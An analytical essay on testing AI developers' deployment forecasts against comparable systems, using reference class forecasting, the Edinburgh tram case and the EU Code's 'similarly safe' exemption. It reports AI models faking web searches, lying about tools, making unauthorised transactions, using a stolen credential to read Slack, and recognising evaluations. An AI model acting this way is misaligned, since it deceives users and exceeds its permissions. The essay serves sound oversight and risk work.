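# Testing an AI developer's forecasts of benefit and harm against comparable systems and adverse scenarios

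## What a deployment forecast claims and what would show it wrong

In April 2026, a team at OpenAI predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The team then counted the cases in real conversations and found 35.2 per 100,000 (Williams, Sheahan et al., *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

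A deployment forecast is a prediction, made before an AI model's release, of how often the model will cause a stated benefit or harm in a stated period and use. Every developer that releases a model is implicitly predicting that it will do enough good, and little enough harm, to be worth releasing, but developers seldom put a number on that prediction. Both the developer and outsiders can test a forecast by comparing it with the record of similar systems already in use and by recalculating it for a scenario in which things go badly.

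The OpenAI example is slightly irregular because the team froze its final predictions after the release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It had registered a first set before the release and then improved its method. This forecast also had the largest error among those for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over several releases.

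### The parts of a forecast

To tell whether a result of 35.2 refutes a forecast of 1.7, a reader has to know what the team counted, among whom, and when. The outcome has to be defined so that two people would count it the same way. Williams and colleagues defined it with a fixed written instruction to another model, the grader, which labels the last reply in each conversation. They used the same grader before and after release, so their forecast is strictly about the grader's labels, including its mistakes.

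The forecast covered only some users and uses of GPT-5.4. The team drew on ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, corporate accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly, so a bank building its own product on GPT-5.4 would learn little from the figure. The forecast period ran from day 7 to day 21 after release, so a trick that users discover in the third month would not be evidence for or against the forecast.

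A forecast also depends on which safeguards it assumes, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document published with that model, reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions in mock workplaces at a rate of 38.0%. The rate fell to 7.4% when the model had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, so a forecast that assumed the wrong condition would be off by a factor of about five. A forecast can also assume safeguards that are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. A forecast that assumed working filters would not have described the system those contractors were using.

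Finally, a forecast needs to compare the release with an alternative. OpenAI could compare GPT-5.4's 35.2 with the 11.0 it measured for the predecessor, GPT-5.2. It could also compare the release with what people would do with rival products if OpenAI released nothing. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing tools, and the choice of alternative can change whether that risk is positive or negative. A model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor may still add harm if it attracts many more users or if they trust it with bigger jobs.

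### Scores, thresholds and verdicts

Developers publish many safety results that look like deployment forecasts but lack some of these parts. A benchmark score is a rate of success or failure on a fixed set of test questions, and the people who choose the questions usually want hard ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". On such prompts, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies 6.7% of the time for sexual content and 16.9% of the time for violence, while Williams and colleagues measured 110.2 and 13.7 cases per 100,000 in real traffic. The test rate was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single correction would turn scores like these into forecasts. A reader who relied on the scores would also have thought unsafe replies were more common for violence than for sexual content,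 when the reverse was true in real traffic.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers some action when a model reaches it. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind evaluations that test for these thresholds, describes how evaluators work out ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes a step such as withholding release. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding is about the model's ability, but the number of attacks that follow also depends on who gets access, what they want, which safeguards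 hold, and the model's propensity (how it tends to behave, as distinct from what it can do).

Verdicts such as "low risk" are the hardest of the three to test. Some can easily be made testable because the developer already has a number. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had previously given to AI models, and its monitor flagged 34 replies for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The company described the prevalence of such behaviour as "very low". A testable version would be: "Over two weeks of coding work by OpenAI staff, with the usual monitoring on, the same monitor will flag between 31 and 125 of every 100,000 Astra tasks at this severity, and fewer than it flags for GPT-5.6 Sol on matching tasks." The range runs from about half to twice the simulated rate of 63 per 100,000, and its width is arbitrary. But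 on 100,000 tasks, chance would typically move a count of 63 by only about eight, so a count of 150 would show the claim wrong. OpenAI treats the simulation as evidence about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety among outside customers.

Verdicts about catastrophe are harder to test. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* put the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same wording for Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing ends their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether the earlier verdicts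 were mistaken, since an incident might refute "very low" or might be something that "not completely negligible" allows for. Three weeks before the change, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had argued partly from that model's similarity to Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company rated "very low". The "low" and "very low" ratings may concern different models and settings, but a reader cannot tell that from the adjectives.

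A developer can test its rating of catastrophic risk without waiting for a catastrophe by forecasting events that would probably come first. For example, it could write (the 5% is illustrative): "With monitoring on for all work that involves tools, we see a 5% chance that one of our models enters another organisation's systems without permission in the next six months, and if it happens we will raise our rating." This commits the developer to a probability and to raising its rating if the event happens.

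### From a test result to harm

To turn a test result into a claim about the world, a forecaster has to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, how many cases that rate would produce at the expected volume of use, and how much harm or good those cases would do.

Test results can fail to predict real use when the test prompts are unlike real ones, as with the scores for sexual content and violence. They can also fail when users do things no tester tried, which happens often, as Chan notes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024). Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra at its highest effort setting, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Given that awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of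 misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way. Test results also do not cover changes someone makes to the model afterwards, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024).

Forecasting how many times a model will misbehave requires forecasting the number of replies and the mix of uses, as well as the rate of misbehavior in each use. If GPT-5.4 wrote ten million replies a day (an invented figure), a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would produce 170 cases of false searching daily, and a rate of 35.2 would produce 3,520. The mix of uses matters because it affects the overall rate. Suppose a model misbehaves once per 100,000 replies in ordinary chat and 50 times per 100,000 when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. If agents' share of the traffic grows from a tenth to three tenths, the overall rate rises from 5.9 to 15.7 per 100,000, even though the model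 hasn't changed.

The forecast then has to estimate how much harm the cases would do. Someone who gets a sum from a fake search is misled about where the answer came from but may lose nothing. In one of the severe cases from OpenAI's Astra simulation, a user asked the model to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The damage could be nil or very large, depending on whose messages they were and what happened next, and a count of flags doesn't measure it. A forecast of benefit also has to estimate effects on people. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasting a gain in health from those 4.2 points would require estimating how many clinicians will ask the model, how many will act on the answer, and what they would have done otherwise.

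Errors multiply across the steps, so a forecaster who is too low by a factor of two at each of the three steps ends up too low by a factor of eight. Errors can also cancel, which is in some ways worse, because people will trust a method more than they should if an inflated rate and an underestimated volume happen to produce the right total. For that reason, it helps to check each step separately where the data allow it.

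### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a developer has released eight models and withdrawn two of them within a month. The base rate of withdrawal, meaning how often it happened in comparable past cases, is 25%. A forecaster who gives the ninth model a 2% chance of withdrawal may be right but should explain why the estimate is so much lower. Eight cases are few, and someone has to decide which cases are comparable. That decision is the central problem of reference class forecasting, which predicts a new case from the results of similar past ones.

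A baseline forecast is a simple prediction that a better method should beat, such as "the same rate as the last model". Williams and colleagues compare the two using what amounts to the factor error, which is the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller. For the false searches, the forecast was 1.7 and the outcome was 35.2, a factor error of about 21, whereas repeating GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given an error of only 3.2. The forecasting method did far better on another misbehaviour, lying about tools. GPT-5.2's rate was 65.0 per 100,000, the team forecast 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the outcome was 206.8, a factor error of 1.04 against 3.2 for the baseline.

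Factor error is the same for a rise from 1 case to 2 as for a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. It also ignores whether a forecast was too high or too low, although Chan points out that overestimating a model's safety may harm society more than underestimating it. When a count is zero, factor error gives no usable value, so the OpenAI team estimates the rate from K cases in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is never zero.

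Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities or rates imply. If a developer gives a 10% chance to each of 100 separate mishaps, about ten should occur, and thirty would suggest that its estimates were too low. A single mishap shows little, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Ten releases without a serious accident are also only weak evidence that the risk per release is nearer 1% than 10%. Such a run would occur about 90% of the time if the risk were 1%, and about 35% of the time if it were 10%.

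### Why the developer should not be the only judge

The developer usually knows the most about its model and holds the private conversations that make good forecasts possible, but it often also holds the only means of checking those forecasts. OpenAI, for example, has published figures on how well its successive models predict text, as a possible common measure of progress, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology press.

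The developer also has a commercial interest in releasing its models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow down releases. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so commercial interest does not decide every case. Still, a developer writes its own forecast and would lose commercially if that forecast were pessimistic.

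Forecasts can also be biased when the forecaster has no motive to slant them. People who plan a project tend to expect it to go better than similar projects have gone, and a safety team predicting how well its own safeguards will work is in much the same position. Asking more insiders may not help. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey on use of the model. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, noted that its own earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence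 that came after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation. The review was only partly independent, since METR also used non-public material from Anthropic.

The British government's AI Security Institute argues in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that independent evaluators can give a fuller picture of a model's capabilities and safeguards than its developer may have. Chan proposes testing how well the developer can predict its model's performance. A regulator would write new tests, describe them in detail, prevent the developer from running them, and ask it to predict whether the model will succeed at each. A developer that does little better than chance probably does not understand how its results carry over to new situations. Outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size, could predict the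 same results to provide a baseline. Chan concedes that it might be simpler just to run more tests. Success would also show only that the developer can predict test results, not that it can predict what happens in real use.

An outsider can check whether a forecast fits what happened before. GPT-5.2's rate of false searching was 11.0, so the forecast of 1.7 implied a fall to less than a sixth, and a reviewer could have asked for the reason before anyone had counted a case. An outsider can also build an adverse scenario, which supposes that the forecast is wrong, and check whether the decision would change. If the rate of false searches is 200 per 100,000, OpenAI would quite possibly release the model anyway and fix the fault later. If severe actions by coding agents run at ten times the simulated rate in a week when the monitoring is down, the decision might well be different, even if every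 earlier model had stayed close to its forecast.

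## Choosing a reference class and correcting a forecast by it

GPT-5.2's rate of false searching was a useful check on the forecast for GPT-5.4, but it came from a single model. With a longer record of forecasts and outcomes, a forecaster can calculate how far off such forecasts usually are and correct the new one by that amount.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977; republished 1979) distinguishes what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what they know about how similar cases turned out. A publisher with a new novel knows its author, style and plot, and also roughly how novels sell. People rely on the details of the case even when these are scant and unreliable, and give too little weight to the results of similar cases. This makes plans too optimistic. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays good. Each mishap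 is unlikely, but if there are twenty independent ones, each with a 5% chance, the builder avoids them all only 36% of the time. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls forecasting from the details of the case the inside view, and forecasting from the results of similar past cases the outside view.

Kahneman had made the mistake himself. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells how he joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert had known the record but hadn't thought of it when he made his own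 guess.

### From past errors to a corrected estimate

Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving the expert's estimate towards the average of the reference class, by an amount that depends on how well experts can predict such things at all:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind sell 4,000 on average, and 80% of the time the editor correctly picks which of two manuscripts will sell better. Kahneman and Tversky approximate ρ as 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If the editor picked no better than chance, ρ would be zero and the corrected forecast would be 4,000 copies for every book of that kind, whatever the editor expected.

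The range around the estimate needs correcting too. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Under standard statistical assumptions, the width of the range for one case should be the width of the class's range multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). With a ρ of 0.4, that is 92% of the class's width, so even a fairly informative impression of the case narrows the range by only about 8%.

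Two researchers of large construction projects, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, describe the simpler version that the British government adopted for transport budgets:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, with at least 20 to 30 in it.
2. Find how far each project's actual cost exceeded its estimate, and so the distribution of overruns.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and raise its estimate accordingly.

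The method pools cost overruns rather than total costs. Kahneman and Tversky recommended this because planners may show the same optimism about projects that have little else in common. It also suits AI releases, since an evaluator can use the ratio of actual to predicted incidents to compare two models with very different numbers of users.

How much to add depends on how much risk the funder accepts. In the British class of 46 rail projects, half had overruns of 40% or less. The overrun was 57% at the 80th percentile and 68% at the 90th. The road figures for the same three percentiles were lower, at 15%, 32% and 45%. A ministry that funds many projects can budget at the 50th percentile and use savings on some to cover overruns on others, but a city building its only tram line would want to budget at the 80th or 90th.

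### The Edinburgh tram

The first practical use came in 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the budget for Line 2 of a planned tram in Edinburgh. The promoters had added £64 million, or 25%, to a base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. Arup applied the rail figures to the base cost and got £357 million at the 50th percentile (255 × 1.40) and £400 million at the 80th (255 × 1.57). *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) describes the £320 million as the estimate that Arup adjusted, but raising that figure by 57% would have given £502 million and counted the promoters' allowance twice. Arup thought even £400 million was probably too low, because the government's percentages applied to projects at the final decision to build, and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

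No one can measure how accurate those forecasts were, because the city built a different line. By 2007 the plan was to run from the airport to Newhaven for £498 million, within a budget of £545 million. The tram opened in 2014, almost three years late, and ended at York Place, short of Newhaven. The city council put the cost at £776.7 million, and the public inquiry put it at £835.7 million after adding items the council had left out (Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, *Chapter 25*).

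The final cost does test the 2007 forecast, which came from an inside view. The planners had listed the risks, judged the likelihood and cost of each, and concluded that an allowance of 15% on construction costs had a 90% chance of being enough. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the actual overrun at 52% in constant prices, which is between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the reference class of 46 rail projects. That figure understates the problem, because the money bought a shorter line than planned. The inquiry expected the whole line to cost more than £1,043 million once the city had built the rest, or 91% over the budget in cash terms.

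Although the planners had access to the rail figures, they argued in 2005 that the tram was "standard civil engineering". In the government review they relied on, that category contained only three projects, all roads, and had a recommended allowance for optimism of 44%. The planners cut this to 24% because they were making progress in managing 237 identified risks. By the final business case they had dropped the separate allowance altogether, partly because they expected their contracts to pass the risks to the builders. None of these measures had yet been shown to work. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*, Flyvbjerg testified that only hard evidence, such as a team's documented record of beating the average, could justify a lower allowance, and that he had never seen one turn out to be justified. By that standard, an AI developer could discount past incidents because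 of its new safeguards only if it had a record of such improvements working in real use.

### How strong is the evidence?

Kahneman and Tversky offered their procedure as a suggestion and noted that nobody had evaluated it systematically. The best evidence since then is more about the bias in forecasts than about how well the procedure corrects it. Flyvbjerg reports that nine in ten of 258 transport projects in 20 countries had cost overruns. The average overrun was 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. This kind of correction needs a steady bias, so that the error in past forecasts resembles the error in the next one.

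That evidence doesn't come from a trial of corrected forecasts, which would record an ordinary and a corrected forecast for each of many new projects and see which came closer. Flyvbjerg writes that the outside view will be more accurate for most projects, but he developed the method, and part of his evidence comes from experiments on simpler tasks. In one experiment, new students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. The researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group's ratings were 20% lower, which was more accurate but still too high. The corrections may also become outdated. When Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the 2004 rail figures with a larger, more recent set, the overrun at the 80th percentile had risen, so a budget set by the old figure would have run out more than 20% of the time.

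The method should help most where forecasters rarely learn how accurate their forecasts were. Weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature were well calibrated without correction. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to constant repetition and feedback. A safety team that forecasts a few releases a year has far fewer outcomes to learn from.

A reference class cannot reveal the risk of an outcome worse than any it contains, and Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is harder to find for new technologies. Even with a good class, the 80th percentile doesn't show how bad the worst fifth of cases will be. Among 63 light rail projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined, 6% overran by at least 143%. The forecast may also change the outcome. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that when a budget contains spare money, people tend to spend it. With AI misuse, a high forecast would probably reduce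 the number of incidents, because a developer that expects more of them may strengthen its safeguards. The forecast would then look too pessimistic.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that reference class forecasting works against deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism, because it starts from past outcomes rather than promoters' claims. But somebody still has to choose the class, and a dishonest planner could have chosen the same three roads as an optimistic one.

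### An invented example with eight releases

Suppose a developer predicts that its next model, an agent, will cause 10 serious misuse incidents in its first six months. It made such a prediction for each of eight earlier releases. The ratios of actual to predicted incidents, in order of release, were 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. All these figures are invented.

The median ratio is 1.35, halfway between 1.2 and 1.5, so the corrected forecast is 13.5 incidents. But only the last three releases were agents. If only those count as similar, the median ratio is 3 and the corrected forecast is 30.

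The choice of class also changes how cautious a forecast of 30 incidents is. It is cautious for the class of eight, where seven of the ratios were 3 or lower, but in the middle of the range for the class of three agents. If the new release is a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones, it is as likely as any of them to have the highest ratio. The chance that its ratio exceeds the previous high of 6, meaning more than 60 incidents, is then one in nine for the class of eight and one in four for the agents.

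The median suits a developer who wants its forecasts to be too high as often as too low. A developer deciding how many investigators to hire over many releases might prefer the mean. The mean ratio for all eight releases is about 2, which gives a corrected forecast of 20 incidents. Without the release that had a ratio of 6, the mean would give only 14.

Before applying any ratio, a reviewer should ask how the developer arrived at the 10. If its staff made their usual estimate, the record of past errors applies. If they already raised the figure because the last forecast was far too low, correcting it again would count the same error twice, which Arup avoided doing in Edinburgh.

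### Does the choice of class make the method arbitrary?

The difficulty is older than the method. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), observed that any single event belongs to many classes, and that these give it different probabilities. Applied to the developer's forecast, the charge of arbitrariness runs as follows:

1. The new model belongs to many classes, such as all the developer's releases, its agents, and its releases with a particular filter.
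2. These classes give different forecasts, here 13.5 and 30.
3. The record of incidents does not show which class is right.
4. If the record doesn't settle the class, the forecaster's preference does.
5. So the corrected forecast reflects the forecaster's preference, and is no better founded than the original 10.

The first two premises are true. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but that doesn't settle whether three agents are enough for the statistics to be reliable. Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for books. The class of all hardback novels gives good statistics, but the novels in it differ widely. Other books by the same author are a closer match, but there may be too few of them to show the range of possible outcomes.

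The conclusion fails even if all the premises hold, because the original 10 also depends on a choice of class. Leaving a forecast uncorrected amounts to assuming a ratio of 1, as if this developer's forecasts had been right on average, and neither class supports that. Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues more generally that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, and that probabilities should be understood as conditional from the start. On this view, "the chance of more than 60 incidents" is incomplete until someone adds "given that the model is an agent from this developer". This doesn't settle what the developer should condition on, but it does mean that the developer can't avoid the choice by going back to the inside view.

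Other replies limit the forecaster's freedom to choose the class. The simplest is to fix the class before seeing the result, so that a developer can't respond to 28 incidents by choosing the class that makes 28 look normal. This does less to stop a developer from choosing the class that gives the lowest forecast, because the eight old ratios are already known. To prevent that, someone who has not seen the ratios should choose the class, or the developer should commit to a rule for choosing it several releases ahead. A class chosen under these safeguards may still be the wrong one.

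Another reply is to report several classes and check whether the choice matters. If the developer has enough staff to handle 40 incidents, both medians support the same decision. If it can handle only 20, the medians support different decisions about whether to release, and readers ought to see that. The Edinburgh planners had at least two other classes besides their three roads: the 46 rail projects, and seven British and Irish light rail schemes in which, according to their business case, no overrun had exceeded 25%. A table with all three would have shown how much the choice mattered.

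A forecaster can also keep all the cases and weight them by similarity. If each agent counts three times as much as each earlier release, the weighted median is 2 and the forecast is 20. The forecaster must then choose weights instead of a class, but any weight from two to four gives the same answer here, so people who disagree about how much more agents should count might still agree on the forecast. Separate rules are needed to decide when two AI models are similar enough to share a class or deserve a given weight.

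The most direct reply to the third premise is to test which class would have predicted best. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend statistical tests for deciding which projects to pool. They found that light rail overruns resembled those of other rail projects, so a class of light rail alone would have left out useful information. We can forecast each of the invented releases from those before it. The middle columns of this table give the factor errors.

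| Ratio used for the next release | Release 5 | Release 6 | Release 7 | Release 8 | Incidents forecast for release 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 10 |
| Median of all earlier releases | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 5.00 | 13.5 |
| Median of the last three | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 30 |
| Ratio of the last release | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 60 |

The wide class barely improves on no correction, and for release 5 it does worse. Copying the last ratio is the most accurate rule in every test. All four rules were too low every time, because the ratios rise from each release to the next. If the order were random, eight ratios would rise at every step only once in 40,320 times, so the record is strong evidence against treating the eight releases as draws from one pool. The third premise is therefore too strong, because the record can be evidence against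 a class.

Real records are unlikely to be so tidy. Even in this one, the agents are also the newest models, so we can't separate the effect of being an agent from the effect of being recent. If being an agent is the cause, 30 is a sensible forecast for another agent. If something has been growing with every release, such as the number of users or the skill of attackers, even 60 may be too low. There are also only four tests, and someone who tries enough rules will find one that fits the past by luck. Choosing a class is a matter of judgement, but I don't think it has to be arbitrary, because it needs an argument about causes that other people can examine and dispute.

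### Structured analogies

Sometimes there are only a few comparable cases, and they have no common number to average. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong proposed a procedure for this situation in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). Each expert lists similar past cases, rates how similar each one is, and matches each past outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator then applies a fixed rule to these answers to produce the forecast, so the expert can't adjust the result to fit a hunch.

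Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies by asking experts to predict the decisions that the parties made in eight real conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, so most of their forecasts were still wrong. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but some of that gain may not be due to the procedure, since experts with such experience might have predicted well without it.

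The eight conflicts had a limited set of possible decisions, so the test is a better guide to questions such as "will the developer withdraw this model within a month?" than to the number of incidents. To answer such a question, a developer with only three earlier agents to compare could ask experts for analogies from rival products or older kinds of software. The experts should rate the similarities before anyone works out which forecast the ratings imply.

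## When two AI systems are similar enough to compare

Before experts can rate how similar two AI models are, they have to agree on what to compare. Two models with the same abilities can do very different amounts of harm, because harm also depends on how each model tends to behave, what it can act on, which safeguards are running, and who uses it.

### Where two systems can differ

Capabilities are the easiest to compare because developers publish test scores. Propensities are harder to compare. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, a difference that mathematics scores don't measure. Even two copies of the same model can be a poor match if their safeguards differ. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made far fewer unauthorised transactions when it had a written policy on approvals.

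Users differ in skill and intent as well as in number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for often leaving unclear whether their danger thresholds assume a novice or an expert attacker. Scale depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If its weights are open, anyone can download and alter it, and the developer can't monitor what they do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends retesting a model after any material change in its tools, agentic abilities or release method, even if the earlier assessment was sound.

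The effect of affordances is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, two models get the same score on every test, and each proposes a command that would wrongly delete customer records in 20 of every 100,000 support tasks. One works in a chat window, where an employee has to read the command and run it. If employees run one in twenty of these commands, 100,000 tasks lead to one deletion. The other model has permission to run commands on the database itself, so 100,000 tasks lead to 20 deletions. A forecaster who used the chat model's record as the base rate for the agent would be too low by a factor of 20, and could not detect the error from the test scores. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to keep estimates of AI risk up to date, makes the general point that a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment.

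Which differences between two systems matter depends on the harm being forecast. Permission to run commands has little effect on how often a model gives bad medical advice in chat, so a chat model that can't run commands might be a good comparator for forecasting bad advice but useless for forecasting how often a system will delete records.

### The European rule for "similarly safe" models

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models because of their "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. The part of the Code that deals with these risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its Appendix 2 excuses a developer from some of the work on a new model if that model is no riskier than a suitable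 older one. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model can qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

The older model has to be a "safe reference model", which means meeting three conditions:

1. Either the model was on the market before the Code's publication, or the developer has put it through the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports.
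2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. It assumes it for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is unacceptable.

A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment. The experts who chaired the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. Time on the market is some evidence that a model is safe, but it is weak evidence about rare harms, and nobody may have looked for more common ones. The exception matters less for the strongest new models, which score too far above those three to be compared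 with them, but it still helps a developer that wants to release a smaller model.

The new model then has to pass three tests to count as "similarly safe or safer":

1. The developer, which has to write risk scenarios in any case, foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.
2. On light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
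3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

If the chat model and the agent differed in the same way, but the risk were a systemic one such as cyberattacks, they would pass the benchmark test. The list of known differences in the last test leaves out affordances and the number of users. Omitting affordances is odd, because the Code requires a developer to know the reference model's affordances and elsewhere treats access to tools as a source of risk. The agent should still fail, since an attack that needs no human involvement is a different scenario and new permissions are reasonable grounds for concern, but that relies on the developer's judgement.

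If the new model passes, the developer no longer has to bring in independent evaluators before release, or give them free access to the model afterwards, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also stop updating the report every six months. The developer must still assess the risk itself, decide whether it is acceptable, report serious incidents, and justify to the AI Office its claim that the models are similar.

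There is a good case for this, because evaluators' time is scarce and they would probably learn little from repeating months of work on a near copy. But most of the duties it removes are ones that let outsiders check the developer's work. A developer that wrongly judges two models to be similar therefore also avoids review by the people most likely to notice the mistake, apart from the AI Office.

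A reference model can lose its status, for instance because of an incident that makes its risk look unacceptable. The new model's developer then has six months to find another reference model or carry out all the duties it skipped. The new model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the developer finds that its risk is unacceptable too. An incident involving a similar model is also a reason to update the new model's report, which the developer must do within a reasonable time.

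### Ten small steps

Suppose a developer releases ten models, one after another, and each scores 1.5 points higher than the last on a test of hacking ability. If the first model scores 40, the tenth scores 53.5. If each step also raises the expected number of attacks by 5%, the tenth model would lead to about 55% more attacks than the first (1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55). Yet each 1.5-point gap is easy to call negligible. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), a study of published benchmark scores, notes that a model's score can change by one to three points between runs with identical prompts.

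Whether the European Commission's Code prevents this depends on which model is the reference for the tenth. The tenth model scores 13.5 points higher than the first, so it clearly fails if the first is the reference, but it can pass if the ninth is. All three tests compare a new model with the reference model, so none of them prevents the drift if each release can become the reference for the next.

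The strongest obstacle to using the second model as a reference for the third is the condition that a reference model released since the Code must have completed the full assessment. The second model skipped the independent evaluation because it resembled the first. The clause on lost status describes such a model as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that the model hasn't completed it. On this reading, the second model can't be a reference for the third, so the developer has to keep comparing new models with the first, and the exemption ends once the difference is more than negligible.

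I think the better reading of the Code is that a "similarly safe" model can't become a reference model, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce these risks. Otherwise, a chain could start from a model released before the Code and run to ten models without an independent evaluation of any of them. No clause expressly rules out the looser reading, though, and a developer could reply that the second model has done everything the Code required of it and that the AI Office has its report.

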